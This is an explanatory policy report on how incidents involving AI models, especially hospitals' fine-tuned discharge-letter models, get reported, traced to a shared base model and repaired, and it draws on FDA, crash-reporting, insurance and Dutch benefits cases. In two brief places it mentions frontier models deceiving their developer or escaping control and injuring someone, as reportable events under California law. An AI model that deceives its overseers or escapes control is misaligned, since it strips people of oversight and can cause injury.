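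*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of a tool called AI Consult, shows how much such a review depends on logs. Over ten weeks, clinicians and staff filed 12 patient safety reports, five from the group without AI and seven from the group with it. That is too few to compare the groups, but reviewers could examine each case. The tool had run silently in the group without AI, so reviewers could see that it had produced several alerts about a young adult with chest pain who later died. It had also produced alerts about an infant who died, but the study hadn't yet begun to record whether clinicians acknowledged alerts, so reviewers couldn't tell whether anyone had seen them.

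### Who has to report what

Several laws require organisations to report incidents involving AI, medical devices or automated vehicles, but the hospital in the example might not have to report under any of them.

| Channel | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; the public may | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement or a similar body if urgent | A summary from 2027 |
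| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers; the public may | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably only summaries |
| EU, systemic-risk models | Model providers | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing routinely |
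| EU, high-risk systems | System providers | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disrupted infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | National market surveillance authority | Nothing routinely |
| US medical devices | Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries; for manufacturers, also malfunctions that could cause them | 30 days for manufacturers, or 5 working days if urgent; 10 working days for hospitals | FDA; hospitals send injury reports to the manufacturer | A searchable database |
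| US automated vehicles | 106 named manufacturers and operators | Crashes soon after or during use of the system | 5 days; monthly for less serious crashes | NHTSA | Crash data every month, with redactions |
| US patient safety | Anyone who chooses to | Errors, near misses and unsafe conditions | None | A patient safety organisation | At most, anonymous findings |

The two state laws apply only to developers of frontier models, and their reporting forms are short. According to IRMI, New York and California both require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. According to Davis Polk, New York's office can also approve federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting. That could eventually spare developers from reporting the same event twice.

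California exempts the reports from public records requests. It shares them with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it is unclear what consequences a report will have. Outsiders also sometimes investigate frontier AI incidents. In August 2026, for example, METR published its investigation of a July incident at OpenAI.

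The EU's duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems comes closest to covering in-house models. One purpose of the reports is to help authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns" early, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The duty, set out in the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. But the rules that make a system high-risk now start later, so the duty will probably apply to almost nothing until December 2027. Even then, it will depend on organisations reporting themselves. A hospital that buys a high-risk system must tell the provider about a serious incident, so at least two organisations know about it. But a hospital that builds its own system is both provider and user, so if it doesn't report an incident, nobody outside may find out.

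The discharge-letter model is far too small to fall under the frontier laws. Writing clinical notes isn't on the EU's high-risk list, and the FDA probably wouldn't treat software that only drafts letters as a medical device. That leaves voluntary reporting. Under a 2005 federal law, an American hospital can send its analysis of the incident to a patient safety organisation, and lawyers generally can't use that analysis in court. But if the hospital has recorded the case as a doctor's slip, the organisation will learn nothing about the model.

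### AI devices in the FDA's database

Even if the letter tool were a medical device, its faults might not reach the FDA. Manufacturers file nearly all device reports in the United States, while healthcare facilities file about 0.5% and voluntary reporters about 0.7%, according to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*. A hospital that builds its own model has no manufacturer to file reports for it, and these figures suggest that hospitals have little practice at filing them. Even among manufacturers' reports, only 71% met the 30-day deadline in an analysis of more than 4.4 million reports cited by *Postmarket Safety Surveillance of FDA-Cleared Prescription Digital Therapeutics*.

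*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports in the FDA's database from 2010 to 2023, little more than one per device over up to 14 years. A system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor together accounted for 63% of the reports. (The paper also says that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of them, but this looks like a mistake, since the four largest product types in its table account for only 82%.) A high count may just mean that a manufacturer reports diligently. Babic and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how often people use each device.

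Many reports lack basic facts. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% didn't record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. The categories can also mislead. The database listed two deaths, both among users of the glucose monitor, but neither report attributed the death to the device. In another case, a manufacturer reported an injury after a heart scan analysis missed a patient's disease, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

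A single case often can't show whether a model is faulty. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient doesn't have it, the model may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, yet a doctor treating just one of them would have no reason to file a report. Babic and colleagues therefore suggest that manufacturers send the FDA updates every three months on changes to the training data, the conditions of use and the model's performance.

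Recalls are another check on incident reports. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 43, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no earlier or later signs of trouble in the FDA's database or in safety notices from 18 European countries. They may have missed some records because they matched them by device and manufacturer name, but public incident reports were evidently a poor guide to which devices would need correcting.

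### Crash reports

The US order on automated-vehicle crashes works better and shows that one regulator can handle reports from many organisations. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) says that the order names 106 companies and should bring in about 9,574 responses a year, each taking about two hours to prepare. The number of companies is not far below the rough estimate of 180 to 270 separate builders among US hospitals.

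A company must report a serious crash within five days if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A crash counts as serious if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user was hit. For vehicles that drive themselves, a crash also counts as serious if a vehicle was towed away. Companies report many of these vehicles' less serious crashes monthly.

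When deciding whether to report a crash, the company only has to establish that its software was on, not that the software caused the crash. The reporting period starts once there is an allegation in a news story or lawsuit, even if the company hasn't verified the facts. NHTSA looks for missing reports by comparing those it receives with police records, press coverage and consumer complaints. The agency says that reports on driver-assistance systems have informed numerous investigations.

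A health regulator could copy this approach by requiring a report whenever a patient suffers serious harm and an AI model drafted or changed a relevant record. Under that rule, the hospital in the example would have had to report the methotrexate letter without first agreeing on who was to blame. It would still have needed the automatic label to know that the rule applied.

The crash reports don't include mileage, so comparing crash counts is a poor way to tell which company is safer. If one company has 50 crashes in 100 million miles and another has 10 in 1 million, the second crashed 20 times as often per mile. NHTSA says it designed the order to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. It also refused requests to include near misses, because reporting them would add to the burden on companies. NHTSA warns on its data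 page that totals can exceed the number of crashes when several companies report the same one, although the current order removed most of this duplication.

Crashes are also much easier to notice than most harm from in-house models. A crash damages a vehicle and usually creates a police record, whereas a letter wrongly refusing an insurance claim looks like any other refusal.

### Faults that journalists and courts brought to light

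The best-known American example is nH Predict, a tool built by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. In 2023, journalists at STAT exposed how the company used the tool, and families sued that November (Potter, 2026). In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Wendell Potter, a prominent critic of the insurance industry, writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. nH Predict isn't a fine-tuned language model, and naviHealth also supplied it to the insurer Humana, but a language model that assessed claims could cause the same harm and be just as hard to notice.

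The families allege that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, out of 100,000 refusals, 200 led to appeals and 180 of those succeeded. Nobody reviewed the other 99,800. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all refusals is probably lower than 90%. But an insurer that counted only proven mistakes would calculate an error rate of 0.18%, which would make even a very bad model look accurate.

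The lawsuit has obtained evidence that a regulator might not get from a questionnaire. In March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it developed and used nH Predict, what its internal AI Review Board said about the tool, and what government investigations had covered. UnitedHealth didn't have to produce the source code, data or medical guidelines behind the tool. The order also cites a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

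Courts are slow, however. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after the families sued. UnitedHealth still disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows that in August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline. The remaining claims depend on plan documents that said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so an insurer that had not promised this might have avoided the suit altogether.

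Appeals could give regulators a faster warning. Potter reports that private Medicare plans refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, which means over 300,000 refusals were reversed. If insurers had to report reversals by model and version, a regulator could see when a new version started producing more of them. Some reversals happen because the patient supplies new evidence, but a sudden rise would still justify an examination. This would work even if neither the patient nor the insurer recognised the problem as an AI incident.

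From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a faulty self-learning model to help choose which applications for childcare benefits its officials should check. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Over more than a decade, officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often demanding a whole year's benefits back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution.

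Each family could see only its own case. Parents' lawyers, the national ombudsman and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws gradually established the pattern. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the tax authority's conduct in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully processing data in the benefits system, including nationality.

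The model was only one of the causes. Officials and courts interpreted the law at the time as requiring very harsh repayments, and some of the wrongful accusations began before the model was in use. But the model's risk scores helped determine who came under suspicion, and the officials who checked an application couldn't see why its score was high. Switching the model off stopped it from selecting more people but didn't cancel anyone's debt, and the government was still compensating families years later.

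### Why one fault looks like many local mistakes

Suppose that the error in the methotrexate letter came from the base model, which sometimes turns weekly doses into daily ones, and that a harmful error of this kind gets through once in 10,000 letters. A hospital that drafts 2,000 letters a year then has 0.2 cases a year, or one every five years. Now suppose that 500 hospitals have fine-tuned the same base model and each uses it this often:

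- letters a year: 500 × 2,000 = 1,000,000
- harmful errors: 1,000,000 / 10,000 = 100
- errors reported, if staff report 5% of them: 5

In a typical year, about 409 of the hospitals would have no case, 82 would have one and only 9 would have two or more, so almost no hospital could notice a pattern by itself. The five reports would probably come from five hospitals, each with its own name for its tool. The hospitals might blame different causes, such as a doctor, the pharmacy or their own training data. An official reading the reports would see five unrelated local errors, even though a single fault had harmed 100 patients.

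To connect the reports, the official needs to know which base model each tool came from, the exact version, and when the hospital fine-tuned it. The date of the incident and the name of any company hosting the model would help too.

| What the reports have in common | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Same base model and version; different hospitals and fine-tuning dates | The base model |
| One hospital; errors only after its latest fine-tuning | That hospital's training data or method |
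| Different base models; same host or fine-tuning software | The shared service or software |

Five reports can be enough to justify a closer look. Suppose another 1,500 hospitals use other base models and file three reports of the same error. The hospitals on the suspect version make up a quarter of the 2,000, so they should file about two of the eight reports if the base model makes no difference. The chance that they would file five or more is about 3%. That isn't proof, especially if the official is checking dozens of models and types of error, because some will look suspicious by chance. But if hospitals reported 20% of cases instead of 5%, 20 of 32 reports would come from hospitals on the suspect version, and the chance of such an uneven result would be less than one in 100,000.

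This calculation also requires the number of hospitals using each base model, which is another reason to collect the list of builders described earlier. The fields in incident reports also have to be the same across sectors. If an insurer's model, built on the same version, misreads "weekly" in a claim for physiotherapy, the report would go to an insurance regulator, which has no particular reason to talk to the FDA. The European Commission wants its reporting rules to fit with a common framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and that framework would be a sensible place to add a field for the base model.

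### Withdrawing and repairing a model

When the hospital learns that its model can change doses, it should first stop further harm. It could switch the tool off, go back to an earlier version without the fault, or add a rule that blocks any letter with a daily dose of methotrexate. Staff could write the rule in an afternoon, but it would cover only one drug, and the base model may make the same mistake with other weekly drugs.

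The hospital then has to find the patients who have already received an incorrect letter. If it labelled the letters that the model drafted, a pharmacist spending three minutes on each could check a year's worth in 100 hours. Searching those letters for weekly drugs first could make this much faster. Without labels, the hospital would have to check every discharge letter, including those written by doctors.

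How to repair the model depends on who holds the weights. A provider that hosts a model can replace it for every customer in one step, or withdraw it at once, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. Withdrawing a model protects customers from the fault but leaves them all without the tool, so a hospital that relies on a hosted model needs another way to do the work. Correcting the base model doesn't correct the versions that customers have fine-tuned through the service. The provider has to retrain or adapt each one, and the customer should then repeat its own before-and-after tests.

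With downloaded weights, the hospital has to do all of this itself. If the old base model has weights W, the fine-tuned copy has weights W + Δ, where Δ is everything the hospital's training changed. When the developer releases a corrected base model with weights W*, an engineer can add the same changes to it, giving W* + Δ. If the hospital used LoRA, Δ is the small added file, which the engineer can attach to the corrected model. If it used full fine-tuning, the engineer first has to find Δ by subtracting W from the copy's weights.

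Adding Δ to W* sometimes works when the two base models are very similar, but it is risky because Δ was trained to work with W. It might bring the fault back or cause a new one, so the hospital should test the result as a new model. If W* has a different size or design, the engineer can't add Δ at all, and the hospital has to fine-tune again from the start. That may take only a few days if the hospital kept the training data and settings, but otherwise it may have to rebuild the dataset.

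The developer of an open-weight model can't make these repairs remotely, and it usually doesn't know who has the weights. Removing the file from its website only stops new downloads from there, and other people may already have posted copies or derived models. A carmaker can write to owners because governments keep registers of vehicles, but no such register exists for model weights. The developer can only publish a warning that names the affected versions, offer a corrected version and hope that builders notice.

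A regulator with a list of builders and their base models could send the warning to all 500 hospitals, set a deadline for replies and inspect any hospital that missed it. If the law gave it the power, it could also order a hospital to stop using its copy of the model. These steps would achieve most of what a recall is for, even though the hospitals would still have the weights.

Hospitals can also plan repairs before they need them. *From Bench to Bedside* describes 2025 draft guidance in which the FDA says device manufacturers should plan how to monitor performance after launch. The agency and regulators in other countries are also developing change plans, which let a manufacturer get certain future modifications approved in advance. A hospital could write a similar plan for its own model, specifying which results would make it switch the model off, who can make that decision at night and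 which older version to restore.

A single hospital will struggle to confirm that a repair has worked. As a rule of thumb, if n uses produce no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. To show that the rate has fallen below one in 10,000, the hospital needs 30,000 letters without an error, which would take 15 years. The 500 hospitals together would need 11 days, assuming that they notice and report every error. If they report only 5% of errors, they need 600,000 letters without a report, which would take about seven months. A hospital on its own would do better to test the corrected model on several thousand invented prescriptions with weekly doses.

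### Mandatory or confidential reporting

A legal duty to report makes it risky to hide serious harm and lets a regulator count cases without relying on goodwill. But the threat of penalties also gives people a reason to admit less, as with the NAIC's questions to insurers. Large numbers of poor reports also cost money to process, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that designers of a reporting system have to weigh this cost against how reliable the reports are.

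In aviation, operators must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, while pilots and other staff can send confidential reports of near misses to a separate system that NASA has run since 1976. The aviation regulator generally won't penalise someone for an unintentional violation if they reported it to NASA within ten days.

Reports of near misses would be particularly valuable for in-house models because near misses are more common than injuries. If pharmacists catch ten wrong doses for every one that harms a patient, the 500 hospitals have 1,000 near misses a year. Even if only 5% are reported, that gives 50 reports instead of the 5 from cases of harm, enough to reveal the fault within months and perhaps before anyone dies. Pharmacists have little reason to hide a near miss if reporting it can't lead to punishment.

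Confidential reporting works less well when the organisation benefits from the fault. An insurer may save money from wrongful refusals, and the Dutch tax authority thought it was catching fraudsters, so neither would have had much reason to report the fault. For decisions about claims and benefits, regulators should therefore require figures that don't depend on anyone admitting a mistake, such as the number of appeals and how many succeed.

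California requires frontier developers to report safety incidents but keeps the reports confidential, which could leave downstream developers uninformed. If a lab discovered that one of its models had escaped its control and injured someone, it would have to tell the state within 15 days. A hospital that had fine-tuned the same model might have to wait for a yearly summary, which may not identify the model. Companies can reasonably keep some technical details private, since publishing a security flaw before it is fixed can help attackers. But once a fix or workaround exists, the people running copies of the model need to know which version is affected and what type of fault it has.

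A health regulator could require hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, and accept confidential reports of near misses from individual staff. It could use the same fields for both kinds of report and publish the base model, version and type of error without naming the reporter. Patients should still be able to get their own records. The 2005 patient safety law already allows this, because it protects the analysis a hospital sends to a patient safety organisation but not the original medical record. The patient who took methotrexate every day could therefore still obtain the letter and use it in court.
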